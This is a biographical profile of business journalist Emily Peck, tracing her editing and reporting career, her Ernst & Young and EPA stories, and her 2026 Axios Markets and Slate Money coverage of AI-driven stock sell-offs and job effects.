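# Emily Peck: business journalist and author of Axios Markets

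## Who is Emily Peck, and what posts has she held?

Emily Peck is an American business journalist. She writes Axios Markets, a weekday morning newsletter on financial markets and the economy from the news company Axios, and co-hosts Slate Money, a weekly podcast on business and finance. She began her career as an editor, working at a legal magazine, The Wall Street Journal and HuffPost, and moved to reporting in 2016. She has worked on housing, careers, pay and the treatment of women in the workplace, and since 2022 also on stocks, bonds and oil. Much of what she now writes about jobs and markets involves artificial intelligence (AI).

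| Dates | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, probably ending in 2007 | The American Lawyer | Editor of *IP Law & Business* |
| 2007 to September 2011 | The Wall Street Journal | Real estate editor of WSJ.com; from 2011, management and careers editor |
| Autumn 2011 to March 2016 | HuffPost/AOL | Managing editor of three AOL sites; later titles include executive business editor |
| March 2016 to 15 March 2021 | HuffPost | Senior reporter |
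| Since May 2018 | Slate | Co-host of Slate Money |
| From July 2021, end date unknown | Fundrise | Content director |
| 1 September to 15 December 2021 | Fortune | Writer for the Worksheet newsletter |
| January 2022 to mid-2025 | Axios | Markets correspondent and co-author of Axios Markets |
| Mid-2025 to February 2026 | Axios | National correspondent (start of title unknown) |
| Since 9 February 2026 | Axios | Author of Axios Markets, with a co-author by September |

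### The editing years

Most of the public information about Peck's early career comes from Chris Roush of the trade site Talking Biz News. Roush (2011), in *WSJ editor leaves for Huffington Post*, reported that Peck had spent five years at American Lawyer editing *IP Law & Business*, a monthly magazine about intellectual property. She assigned stories to staff and freelance reporters, edited their copy, coordinated the art and oversaw each issue's production. Roush gave no dates for the job, but Adweek's *The Huffington Post Grabs Wall Street Journal Veteran* reported that she had been at the Journal since 2007. She therefore edited the magazine from about 2002 to 2007 if she moved directly to the Journal, or earlier if there was a gap between the jobs.

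Both titles Roush listed for her at the Journal are editing jobs, though Adweek described her as a writer there. As real estate editor of WSJ.com, she ran the paper's online housing coverage. She supplemented the print stories with interactive graphics, slideshows, columns and features, edited a real estate blog, and made sure search engines could find it all. The date she started that job has not been published, so she may have held another job at the paper first. She became management and careers editor in 2011 and was leaving by late September that year, so she held the job for less than nine months.

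Peck next took a new post as managing editor of AOL Jobs, AOL Real Estate and DailyFinance.com, under Peter Goodman, a former New York Times business journalist. Two of the three sites matched the desks she had just run at the Journal. In a memo that Adweek quoted, Goodman said the sites helped readers with "the real life issues of home, job and money". The internet company AOL and The Huffington Post, later renamed HuffPost, had merged their editorial operations earlier in 2011. A number of business journalists at DailyFinance.com and AOL's other business sites lost their jobs, while the merged company recruited hard from the Journal and other large newsrooms.

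She stayed at HuffPost for more than nine years. Roush (2021), in *Peck among those laid off at HuffPost*, lists two further titles from her time as an editor there, managing editor of business coverage and executive business editor, but gives no start date for either. She became a senior reporter in March 2016 and from then on wrote about business, the economy and gender inequality, including stories on the accounting firm Ernst & Young. *Articles by Emily Peck*, her author page at Grist, an environmental news site that republished her HuffPost work, lists the same three subjects as her beat. HuffPost laid her off in March 2021, along with nearly 50 other staff, after BuzzFeed bought the site. Her last day was 15 March.

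Roush reported in 2011 that Peck has a master's degree in political science from Columbia University. Later notices call it an M.A. or describe her only as a Columbia graduate. None gives a year or names her undergraduate college.

### Fundrise, Fortune and the move to Axios

About nine and a half months passed between Peck's layoff and her start at Axios. The exact dates of her jobs in this period are the hardest in her career to establish because the jobs overlapped. In July 2021 she became a content director at Fundrise, a financial technology company for real estate investing and the only employer on her record that is not a news organisation. Ahmed (2021) reported in *Peck joins Fundrise as content director* that her first project was to build a newsletter covering economics, business, psychology, gender and tech, and that she would continue Slate Money and some freelance work.

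Some of her outside writing was for Fortune. The magazine's author page, *Emily Peck*, lists 14 newsletter pieces between 1 September and 15 December 2021, one for every Wednesday except two. They ran in Worksheet, Fortune's newsletter about working life, and covered topics such as pay rises, meetings and paid leave. There is no record of whether Fortune employed her or paid her by the piece, or of when she left Fundrise. She may well have done both jobs through the autumn, since a weekly column can be written alongside a day job and the announcement of her Fundrise post had allowed for freelancing.

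Peck probably joined Axios in January 2022, though some accounts say 2021. Her last listed Fortune column appeared on 15 December, and Ahmed (2022), in *Axios expands biz team with two new hires*, announced her appointment on 3 January. When she returned to the newsletter four years later, Roush (2026), in *Peck returns to Axios Markets newsletter*, wrote that she had been a correspondent at the company since 2022. She could have accepted the job in December, which would explain the earlier year, but no dated source shows her working there before January.

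Ahmed's 2022 notice lists The New York Times and Politico among the places where Peck had worked, without titles or dates, but neither appears in Roush's career summaries of 2011, 2021 and 2026 or in Ahmed's own notice from six months earlier. Freelance articles would fit this pattern better than staff jobs, particularly if Peck wrote them in the second half of 2021. An early junior post that later summaries skipped would also fit. Because the question is unresolved, the table above omits both organisations.

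### Axios and its markets newsletter

Axios is a news company in Arlington, Virginia. Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz, journalists and executives from Politico, founded it in 2016 and launched it in 2017. Cox Enterprises bought it in 2022 for $525 million. Axios is known for short articles, most of them under 300 words and reliant on bullet points, and newsletters are central to its business. Axios Markets began in December 2018 under Dion Rabouin, a reporter from Yahoo Finance. *Axios hires Yahoo Finance's Rabouin* (Roush, 2018) described it as a weekly look at business, finance and markets, but it was a daily by the time Peck arrived. Axios' subscription page, *Sign up for free newsletters*, now lists it in a "Business Suite" with two sister newsletters, Macro and Closer.

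Each edition opens with a greeting, a line or two on how stock futures are trading and a list of what is coming, followed by a word count and a reading time. The main story comes next, always under the heading "1 big thing", and then one or more shorter items. Nearly every paragraph in a story starts with a bold label showing its purpose. "Why it matters" introduces the significance, "By the numbers" the data and "Yes, but" the complication, and bullets underneath give figures and quotations.

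*Oh, Gluts!* (Peck and Phillips, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, is a typical edition. It runs to 990 words, which Axios estimates take three and a half minutes to read. Peck's lead story argued that oil and shares were both going from scarcity to possible oversupply. Under "Why it matters" she wrote that more supply usually means lower prices, which is good for households with high energy bills but less clear for investors. For oil, she cited the International Energy Agency's projection of a fourth-quarter surplus, along with the objection that countries might buy heavily to refill their stockpiles and keep prices from falling far. For shares, she charted Federal Reserve data on net equity issuance, the value of new shares that companies sell minus the value of those they buy back or retire. It had reached an annual rate of $612.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after two decades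 in which American companies had mostly been net buyers of their own stock.

The quotations in that story came from notes by JPMorgan analysts and the investor Bob Elliott, a call hosted by the bank Jefferies, and a portfolio manager's remarks to Reuters, rather than from Peck's own interviews. She credited each source. She contributed the pairing of the two markets, the chart and the judgement about what it all meant. This is ordinary practice for a daily markets letter. Peck's own view is best found in the label lines, because the bullets under them mostly give other people's views.

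The 8 September 2026 edition departed from this pattern by leading with a class at the University of Virginia School of Law, where Mitu Gulati had set students a hypothetical presidential memo about a deliberate default on US government debt. *Imagining the unthinkable* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) treated the exercise itself as the news and used it to show how far worry about America's financial standing had spread.

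### Handovers in 2025 and 2026

Axios hired Peck while it was expanding its business coverage. Around the same time, it hired Neil Irwin from The New York Times as chief economics correspondent and Nathan Bomey from USA Today to co-lead Closer, according to the hiring notices collected under Talking Biz News' *Axios correspondent Walsh departs*. The notice of Peck's hiring did not name her co-author on Axios Markets, Matt Phillips, another former Times reporter. Phillips had started in December 2021, according to Talking Biz News' report of his move to Sherwood Media, the editorially independent news arm of the brokerage Robinhood. The last edition from his first stint listed on his Axios author page, *Matt Phillips*, is dated 23 February 2024.

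Peck remained a co-author until mid-2025. Roush (2025) reported in *Axios hires Mills as senior markets reporter* that Axios hired Madison Mills that June as "author" of the newsletter. Mills had been anchoring a daily markets show at Yahoo Finance. Peck stayed at Axios as a national correspondent, covering the economy and how public policy affects the way Americans live and work. Axios did not publicly announce the date of her title change, so she may have held the new title before Mills arrived.

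The arrangement lasted about eight months. On Friday 6 February 2026, Axios (2026) ran Mills's farewell to readers, in which she said that she was moving to AI+, the company's newsletter on artificial intelligence, and that Peck would be back on Monday. Mills said her move showed how closely the stock market had become tied to AI. *Mills to cover AI for Axios* (Roush, 2026) quotes the announcement of her new job covering AI full time, in which VandeHei named the effects of AI on business, society and work as one of three changes on which Axios would concentrate. Peck took over the markets newsletter in a week when investors were dumping software shares because they feared what AI would do to the companies behind them.

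In late March her author page, Axios' *Emily Peck*, still gave her title as national correspondent, although it listed a new edition of Axios Markets for each working day. By June the company's short profile, Axios' *Emily Peck* (2026), described her as the author of the newsletter.

Peck was still writing Axios Markets in December 2026, by then with Phillips, who had returned to Axios. The exact date of his return is not public, but they shared the byline on the 8 September edition. On 1 December, Peck wrote the lead on oil and shares, and Phillips wrote about the stock market's losses in November.

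### Slate Money

Peck has co-hosted the podcast, which the online magazine Slate publishes weekly, since May 2018, when she was a reporter at HuffPost. She kept the role through the layoff, the months at Fundrise and both of her spells on Axios Markets, and Roush still listed it in February 2026.

Her co-host Felix Salmon is a financial journalist who previously wrote finance blogs for Reuters and Condé Nast Portfolio. The Milken Institute's speaker profile *Felix Salmon*, from his time as chief financial correspondent at Axios, names him as the host of the show. Salmon joined Axios in August 2018, three months after Peck joined the podcast, so they were on air together for more than three years before they became colleagues at Axios. He also wrote the weekend edition of Axios Markets until he left the company at the end of May 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Axios chief financial correspondent Salmon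 is departing*).

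## What did Peck report about the workplace before Axios?

Peck's best-known story from before Axios is probably her October 2019 HuffPost investigation of a training course for women at Ernst & Young (EY), one of the world's largest accounting firms. It grew out of her article eight months earlier about a former EY partner. Both stories drew on internal documents and the account of a woman who had left the firm, and both included the firm's reply. A year later, she and a colleague reported on a letter from inside a federal agency in much the same way. Her Fortune columns of late 2021 cover similar subjects but openly argue for a point of view.

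### Karen Ward's case against Ernst & Young

In September 2018 Karen Ward, a former EY partner in real estate investment banking, filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination laws. According to her lawyers, Wigdor LLP, she alleged that her direct supervisor had sexually harassed her, that male leaders regularly entertained clients at strip clubs, and that the firm punished her for complaining and eventually fired her. EY told HuffPost that it fired her solely because she missed her performance goals.

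Peck's story about Ward ran on 11 February 2019. The accounting trade site Going Concern quoted it at length in *EY Won't Waive Arbitration Provision for Ex-Partner*. In the quoted passages, Peck compares EY's records with Ward's. EY's documents recorded a decline in Ward's results and repeated warnings to close more deals. Ward's emails showed that she had complained about how her male colleagues treated her, though she never called it sexual harassment or discrimination. Her papers also credited her with a $4.95 million deal in the month before her dismissal, but EY said she had not led it. Peck wrote that Ward's papers "paint a more complicated picture". That description is fair, because the papers showed that Ward had complained but could not establish why the firm dismissed her.

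The article also explained that the dispute would stay largely out of public view because Ward had agreed, before joining EY, to take any claim to private arbitration instead of court. Arbitration limited the evidence she could demand and left her little room to appeal. EY refused to release her from the agreement, and by that October she had spent nearly $200,000 to get her complaint heard. In July 2019, 67 New York legislators sent a letter rebuking the firm over its arbitration policy. The New York State Senate's *Bipartisan Group Of 67 Legislators Rebukes Ernst & Young Over Arbitration Policy* (2019) attributed the letter to Ward's experience and did not mention press coverage.

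### The "Power-Presence-Purpose" training

In an interview for a HuffPost newsletter by Storey, *Women at Ernst & Young instructed on how to dress*, Peck said that several current and former EY workers had contacted her after the Ward story appeared. One of them, a former executive director in her early forties, became her next source. Peck called her "Jane" because the woman feared damage to her career. When they met, Jane showed Peck a 55-page presentation from a course she had attended.

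In a HuffPost investigation published on 21 October 2019, Peck described a day-and-a-half seminar on leadership and empowerment called Power-Presence-Purpose. About 30 women executives attended it in June 2018 at EY's office in Hoboken, New Jersey. The firm had hired a consultant, Marsha Clark, to teach promising women how to build networks, negotiate and lead teams. The seminar did not cover harassment, although a few months earlier EY had settled a discrimination complaint from a partner, Jessica Casucci, who said that a male partner had sexually assaulted her.

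The written materials Peck reported on included a presentation that recommended a good haircut, manicured nails and well-cut clothes, and warned women not to flaunt their bodies because "sexuality scrambles the mind". A list of "Invisible Rules" contrasted men, who speak at length because they believe in their ideas, with women, who "often ramble and miss the point". Before the seminar, participants rated themselves on a score sheet of masculine and feminine traits. The masculine traits included ambition, analytical thinking and leadership ability. The feminine traits included "Childlike", "Gullible" and "Yielding", and none related to leadership.

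Other details came from Jane's memory and notes. She said Clark advised the women not to confront men in meetings and to sit at an angle to a man, legs crossed, because men find face-to-face conversation threatening. She also recalled hearing that women's brains are 6% to 11% smaller than men's. The comparison that spread most widely, about concentration, was that women's brains soak up information like pancakes soaking up syrup, while men's are like waffles, which collect it in separate squares.

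Peck wrote that the slides did not make clear whether the "rules" were instructions or examples of false stereotypes, and that Jane had understood them as instructions. She also reported that several other participants did not reply to HuffPost and that Clark declined to discuss the presentation. Peck told Storey that finding experts in executive education for women was an important part of the work because she had not wanted to publish outrageous quotations without context.

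Robin Ely of Harvard Business School said there was little evidence for the differences in character between men and women that the course assumed. Evelyn Carter, a diversity consultant, thought it right to discuss stereotypes but objected that the course appeared to teach women to live with them. Deborah Kolb of Simmons College said that women often enjoy such programmes but become disillusioned when the advice fails at work. EY's main defence was that participants had rated the course highly, but as Kolb's point suggests, high ratings at the end of a seminar are weak evidence that it helped anyone's career.

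Toward the end of the article, Peck argued that decades of advice to dress differently, learn golf or "lean in" had mostly made women feel like failures. She wrote that the real obstacle was organisations that reward assertiveness in men and penalise it in women. She drew on academic research for this argument, but the judgement of the advice industry was her own.

Going Concern, a site with no sympathy for EY, objected to the story in a sarcastic post, *EY Thinks Women Are a Bunch of Dumb Sluts*. It accused HuffPost of cherry-picking passages and of not publishing the whole presentation so that readers could judge it. The complaint about publication is reasonable, but the cherry-picking charge looks weaker now that the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights has examined the course materials. Its *Memorandum of Agreement* with EY, signed in May 2021, records that some of the materials rested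 on gender stereotypes and encouraged women to follow gender-based "rules", which is how Jane had understood the slides. The claims about brains came almost entirely from *The Female Brain*, a widely criticised book from 2006.

### The firm's response and the end of the course

Before publication, EY told Peck that any isolated parts of the course "are taken wholly out of context". It gave her praise from two employees and said that it offered PPP because some women had asked for it. But after the story spread, the firm told CBS News that the course included offensive content and that it should never have offered it to any of its women (*Ernst & Young cancels seminar that told women not to "flaunt" bodies*).

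Two days after publication, HuffPost obtained an email and video from Kelly Grier, the firm's US chair. Peck is probably the author of HuffPost's *Ernst & Young Chair Responds To Sexist Training*, which invited readers to write to her. It reported that Grier admitted mistakes and said she would not have become chair if she had followed such advice. Grier also said the media had pursued the story only for clicks, but the firm cut that remark from the video later the same day.

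Accounts differ on whether EY dropped the course before or after Peck's article:

- **Before publication:** EY told Peck in October 2019 that the course had been under review for months, that June 2018 was the last session of "that version", and that it no longer offered the course "in its current form". The New Jersey agreement dates the course from about February 2015 to September 2019, which would mean it ended before she first asked about it.
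- **After publication:** The Mary Sue's *Women's Brains Are Like Pancakes & More Enraging Nonsense* reported that EY announced the end of the programme a few hours after the story appeared. CBS News also presented the cancellation as a reversal of the firm's earlier defence.

The accounts are compatible if a revised version of the course ran after June 2018 and stopped in September 2019, and EY abandoned the course permanently only after the article. The phrase "in its current form" allowed for another revision. Peck's story led the firm to disown the course publicly, but the course had probably already stopped running by then.

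Noguchi (2019), in *Post-#MeToo, Ernst & Young Grapples With Diverging Views Of Its Culture*, reported on EY's wider culture for the public radio network NPR on 7 November. Her report, which MPR News carried in full, relied on HuffPost for the contents of the training but added an interview with Ward, who described a "frat house" culture and said the course was entirely consistent with her experience. In EY's favour, it reported that after the #MeToo movement the firm had appointed Grier, set up a team to investigate complaints and required staff to report romantic relationships at work, and that two magazines had ranked it among the best places for women to work. EY told NPR that it had fired Ward because her business unit lost money.

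The article also had legal consequences. In *Division on Civil Rights Concludes that Training Program Violated Law* (2021), the New Jersey Attorney General's Office traced the state's inquiry to the 2019 news reports. It did not name an outlet, but HuffPost had broken the story. The state concluded that the course violated its ban on employment discrimination. EY denied any violation but agreed to pay $100,000, create a $500,000 scholarship programme and require anti-discrimination training for its New Jersey staff.

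### Dissent at the Environmental Protection Agency

On 2 November 2020, Peck and Alexander C. Kaufman reported in *EPA Staff Slam Trump Anti-Diversity Orders as "Punitive And Demeaning"* that at least 80 employees of the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of General Counsel, more than a third of its staff, had signed a letter against an order by President Donald Trump. The order banned diversity training that taught ideas such as systemic racism, white privilege and unconscious bias in federal agencies and at companies with government contracts. The Hill's *EPA legal staff push back against Trump order on diversity trainings* credited HuffPost with the scoop and called the signatories lawyers. Peck and Kaufman called them only "employees", which is safer because a legal office also has support staff.

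The letter, which HuffPost obtained, warned that the order would further institutionalise racism in the government and conflict with the First Amendment. The full article, republished by Mother Jones as *They Are Punitive and Demeaning* (2020), added an account from an employee who spoke anonymously for fear of reprisal. The employee said that white staff had repeatedly mistaken Black colleagues for one another, and South Asian colleagues for one another, and that an office committee on anti-racism had started to bring such problems into the open. The order "drove those conversations underground", though it did not force the committee to disband. An EPA spokesman replied that the order was fully consistent with the agency's commitment to equal treatment.

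The letter is solid evidence of organised opposition inside the office. The evidence of an effect on daily work comes mostly from that one employee, though HuffPost had reported the previous week that the EPA cancelled an LGBTQ Pride event because of the order.

### The Fortune columns

Peck wrote more freely in Worksheet, where most columns combined other outlets' reporting, an interview or two and her own opinion. She was probably a contractor, because her colleagues at Fortune (2021) called her a contributor and her email address there was on a domain for consultants.

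Peck's column of 15 September 2021, *Recruiters stalk a certain kind of engineer and miss* (Peck, 2021), is about automated screening of job applicants. Its main figure comes from a report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, which estimated that the United States had more than 27 million "hidden workers". These are people who want to work but whom employers overlook, for instance because they took time out to care for a relative, have health problems or have been in prison.

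Screening software contributes to this because it can reject applicants who miss just one of an employer's requirements before a recruiter sees their applications. Peck cited examples from The Wall Street Journal in which employers rejected nurses whose résumés lacked "computer programming" when the job actually required data entry, and retail clerks who had no experience of "floor-buffing".

Peck concluded that companies, not applicants, had to fix the process, and that those that didn't would "surely lose the war for talent". She agreed with the report that hiring hidden workers is a competitive advantage, not charity. She also stressed that people design the algorithms, and hinted that white male engineers build their own biases into them. Brenda Darden Wilkerson, who runs a nonprofit for women in technology, made a similar point in the column. But the nurse and clerk examples support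 a simpler explanation, which is that employers had written needlessly specific requirements and the software applied them literally.

Peck (2021) opened *Suddenly workers have all the leverage*, published on 10 November, with staff who quit en masse at a McDonald's in Bradford, Pennsylvania, where they earned $9.25 an hour. They easily found other jobs, including at a nearby Burger King paying $10 and a lumber mill paying $11.50. Peck took the facts from The Washington Post and added her own reaction: "you truly love to see it." Her Fortune headlines that autumn included advice to ask for a raise "now" and an assurance that readers' imposter syndrome "isn't your fault". She also wrote two columns on paid leave, one of which called it "desperately needed".

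Peck was less certain a week later in her column *Is workplace flexibility a trap?* (2021), which asked whether hybrid work would harm the women it was supposed to help. The column summarised an article she had just written for Politico Magazine, which probably explains why Axios's hiring notice listed Politico among her earlier outlets. She worried about the "mommy track", a term from 1980s law firms for the stalled careers of women who accepted flexible hours. She cited research published by the Minneapolis Federal Reserve that found mothers able to work remotely during the pandemic were more likely than fathers to quit. She also cited a survey of senior executives in which 97% agreed that working from home benefited women, while 70% said remote and hybrid staff might miss promotions because they were less visible.

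Neither finding shows that hybrid work had held women back, because the first is about quitting when schools were remote and childcare was scarce, and the second is about what executives expected. Peck's most direct evidence on promotion was a few women's accounts and her own observation that capable colleagues with flexible schedules "didn't ever seem to move up". She presented that observation as a personal impression and said she was not sure how much had changed since the 1980s. Marianne Cooper, a Stanford sociologist, told her that it might be too early to tell, because a woman might have to miss several promotions before she noticed a pattern.

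## What has Peck reported and said about AI, jobs and markets?

Peck wrote about automation as early as 2021, in a Fortune column about software that rejects job applicants. In February 2026 she returned to Axios Markets during a fall in share prices that investors blamed on AI, and later that month she discussed it on *What Next: TBD*, Slate's technology podcast. Over the following three months she took part in several Slate Money episodes about AI and interviewed the economist Daron Acemoglu about its effect on jobs.

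### The AI scare trade

AI had been pushing share prices up for about three years. According to Axios' *AI keeps powering and pressuring the Nasdaq* (2026), the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 30% between its low in April 2025 and its peak that October. Early scares were about the companies building AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-source model good enough to cast doubt on the lead of American AI labs, and in the autumn investors briefly baulked at how much tech companies planned to spend. In early 2026 investors began to fear for the companies that AI might replace.

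The AI scare trade usually starts when an AI company releases a tool that does some of what another company charges for. Investors guess that customers will switch to the tool or use it to build their own replacement, so they lower their forecasts of the second company's profits. Because a share price reflects profits expected many years ahead, the shares can fall long before the company loses any customers. Investors then look for other businesses that offer similar work and sell those shares too.

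Software stocks fell first. Axios put the losses at $1 trillion and blamed the launch of Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes software from plain-language instructions. That can't be quite right, because Anthropic first released Claude Code in early 2025. Newer products and a growing sense of what such tools could do are more likely triggers. Pringle (2026), in *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout*, pointed to an earlier mistake by investors, who had bet that "almost every tech company would come out a winner". If so, some of the fall would eventually have happened without any new threat from AI.

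The selling then spread. Reuters' *From software to real estate, U.S. sectors under the grip of AI* (2026) listed private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks), real estate brokers, data analytics, legal services and insurers among the sectors hit. Choe (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.6% on Thursday 12 February, its second-worst day since Thanksgiving.

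The oddest case was in trucking. Algorhythm Holdings, which had sold karaoke machines until the previous summer, said in a press release that it had increased freight volume without adding staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that the release triggered a sell-off in trucking shares. Axios' *The AI scare trade accelerates* (2026) used the episode to show how little news it now took to move a whole industry's shares.

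That story appeared on the Friday of Peck's first week back on the newsletter. She may have written it, but this is unconfirmed. In it, Axios compared AI to the internet at the turn of the century, another technology that looked likely to reshape business in ways nobody could yet describe. That uncertainty had excited investors at first but now unnerved them. Axios added that the declines were fairly small, shares were still near record highs, and no one really knows why the market moves.

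The last of those caveats applies to the scare trade itself. A week earlier, in her farewell edition, Peck's predecessor, Madison Mills, had asked why AI shares weren't rising if software shares were falling because AI would replace software. A fund that tracks big technology companies was down more than 4% for the year. Mills wrote in Axios that investors had grown bored with promises and nervous about costs, with JPMorgan expecting AI data centres to cost more than $5 trillion to build.

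So investors had at least two fears: that AI would ruin other companies, and that the companies building it would never earn their money back. Both could come true if competition between AI companies passed most of the savings to customers and left little profit for either the old software firms or the new AI firms.

Some of the money went into consumer staples, companies that make and sell everyday goods such as soap and food. On 5 February, when the S&P 500 fell 1.2%, staples and utilities were the only sectors to gain. Staples were up 12% for the year by then, their best performance since 1997. Mills wasn't sure whether investors believed in these businesses or just didn't know what else to do with their money.

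### Peck on Slate's podcasts

Peck appeared on *What Next* about a week after the trucking sell-off, in an episode titled *The A.I. Disruption Is Here*. In its description of the episode, Slate wrote that tech companies had been driving the market up by promising an AI revolution while workers wondered what place they would have in it, and that the rest of the market now faced the same question. Axios had made a similar comparison on 13 February, when it wrote that investors were catching up with ordinary Americans who already feared for their jobs. The similarity is weak evidence that Peck wrote the Axios story, since many people were making the comparison that month. Slate's description is also publicity, so it establishes what she discussed but not what she concluded.

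Slate Money's episode descriptions also mostly give the hosts' views jointly. On 14 March Peck, Felix Salmon and their co-host Elizabeth Spiers questioned the technologist and journalist Paul Ford about AI. Slate titled the episode "A.I. Is a Hyperobject", a philosopher's term for something so spread out in space and time that nobody can see the whole of it. Ford talked about how "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it, could change small businesses and large corporations. This bears on the software sell-off, because a small firm that can make its own booking system has less reason to pay for a subscription to someone else's.

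Later episodes were more about money. In early April the hosts discussed OpenAI's $122 billion investment round and tried to make sense of its valuation. Two weeks later they discussed Allbirds, a sneaker company that had announced a move into AI infrastructure. According to Slate, they explained why the absurd-sounding plan was "actually a pretty clever piece of financial engineering". This was a judgement about raising money, and doesn't imply that any of them thought Allbirds would be good at running computers. The plan, like the karaoke company's effect on trucking shares, depended on investors reacting strongly to anything connected with AI.

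The hosts were more sceptical about Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported $110 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026, partly because the AI boom had increased demand for computing. In the 2 May episode, they discussed reasons to doubt that the result was a sign of future growth, including changes in how people find information online. On 16 May, they discussed how the boom had made semiconductor chips the "It Girl of the global economy".

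Peck addressed AI and employment most directly in these months when she interviewed Acemoglu, an MIT professor who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. The interview, titled "The AI Job Apocalypse is Avoidable", ran on 28 April in Money Talks, Slate Money's interview series. Acemoglu bases his argument on the difference between two uses of AI. Automation shifts a task from a worker to a machine, which lowers demand for that worker unless new tasks appear. "Pro-worker" technology makes workers better at their jobs or able to do new things, as when a diagnostic tool lets an electrician fix faults that used to need a specialist. Which use dominates depends partly on what companies choose to build.

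According to MIT News, Acemoglu thinks the second use is natural because artificial and human intelligence are quite different, so each can supply what the other lacks. But a company may still find it cheaper to replace workers than to help them. If complementary tools are possible but not the most profitable, someone has to change the incentives.

The optimism in the title is Acemoglu's. Peck chose a subject close to her earlier reporting on how employers treat workers, but she may not share her guest's view. It is also unclear whether she has taken a public position on AI safety or regulation. The Ford episode touched on wars fought with AI, and the 16 May episode covered the race between the United States and China to develop the technology, but Slate's descriptions of them include no policy view from her.

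### Layoffs and missing jobs

Layoffs that employers attribute to AI are one measure of how close the economy was to the job apocalypse that Acemoglu wanted to avoid. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 17,375 such cuts announced in the first nine months of 2025. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025), which is not confirmed as Peck's, compared that figure with the 208,227 cuts that the firm attributed to economic conditions and the 293,753 it attributed to DOGE. The cuts attributed to DOGE, the Trump administration's effort to shrink the federal government, were about 17 times as numerous as those attributed to AI.

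These counts depend on what employers say. An executive may credit AI for a cut that weak sales would have forced anyway, because it makes the company look modern, or may keep quiet about AI to avoid a fight with staff. Even an honest attribution can mislead about the total number of jobs. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that he had cut his customer service staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads". But Axios' *AI job anxiety* noted that he had also said the company would hire thousands of salespeople.

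Broader studies from 2025 found little sign of mass displacement. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the mix of occupations in the American workforce over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and found no discernible disruption. The mix looked much as it had in the early years of the personal computer and the internet. This measure would miss some kinds of harm, though. If employers stop hiring junior accountants but keep the senior ones, accountants' share of the workforce may barely move for years.

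Axios' *AI is creating more work, countering the doomers for now* (December 2025) reported a more cheerful result from the fund manager Vanguard. Over the previous two years, jobs and wages had done better in the occupations most exposed to AI than in less exposed ones.

The 2026 figures are less reassuring. Business Report's *AI isn’t crushing the labor market* (2026), which summarised Wall Street Journal reporting, put announced layoffs overall at roughly 300,000 in the first four months, 10% fewer than a year earlier. But more than 85,000 tech workers had lost their jobs, and Meta, Amazon and Oracle were among the companies that linked their cuts at least partly to AI.

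The strongest challenge to the layoff counts came in November from two of Peck's colleagues. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend, there would have been about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual total of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

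The researchers said employers had never hired these workers, rather than hiring them and laying them off. If that's right, layoff counts miss most of the change because they don't include people who were never hired. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level work was also 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, but it had hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

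None of this proves that AI caused the gap. Irwin and Brown reported the researchers' warning that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. The Vanguard result is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in exposed occupations, although the two studies cover different groups of workers and use different baselines. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, from Stanford's economic policy institute, argues that the effect on total employment is probably small, but that AI may be partly responsible for the hard time new graduates are having.

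That evidence supports the job anxiety that framed Peck's *What Next* interview more than it supports the word "apocalypse". Young people looking for a first office job have the most reason to worry, and the damage to them would not show up as layoffs. The evidence also makes the question she put to Acemoglu somewhat more urgent. In the same story, Irwin and Brown described a different remedy proposed by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents. He would put full employment ahead of cash payments to workers who lose their jobs, and use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

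### The autumn sell-off

AI was only one of Peck's subjects after she took over the newsletter. In late March, the five most recent stories on her Axios author page were about oil and the conflict with Iran, private credit, Wall Street's mood and the dominance of "superstar" companies in the stock market, and none had AI in the headline. The war had pushed up oil prices, which for a while were a bigger market story than AI.

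AI became the market's focus again in November, when shares in the companies building it fell sharply. On 5 November the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5%, according to the Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The explanations were the high cost of borrowing to build data centres, share prices that critics called a bubble, and the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections two days earlier, which raised the possibility that governments would pause data centre construction.

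Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that the S&P 500 fell 3.7% in a second wave of selling on 20 November, leaving it more than 10% below its October record. The chipmakers Nvidia, Micron, Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices were sold most heavily. Anthropic, which had gone public the day before, dropped 9.1%.

Investors sold trucking firms and insurers in February because they thought AI might work too well, and chipmakers in November because they doubted that the spending on AI would continue or pay off. The autumn losses were much larger because the biggest AI companies make up so much of the index.

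In her 1 December lead on oil and shares, Peck took up a problem that the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky had raised in Mills's farewell edition. Kedrosky predicted that AI companies going public would draw money away from the existing tech giants. Peck's figure for net share issuance predated Anthropic's November sale.
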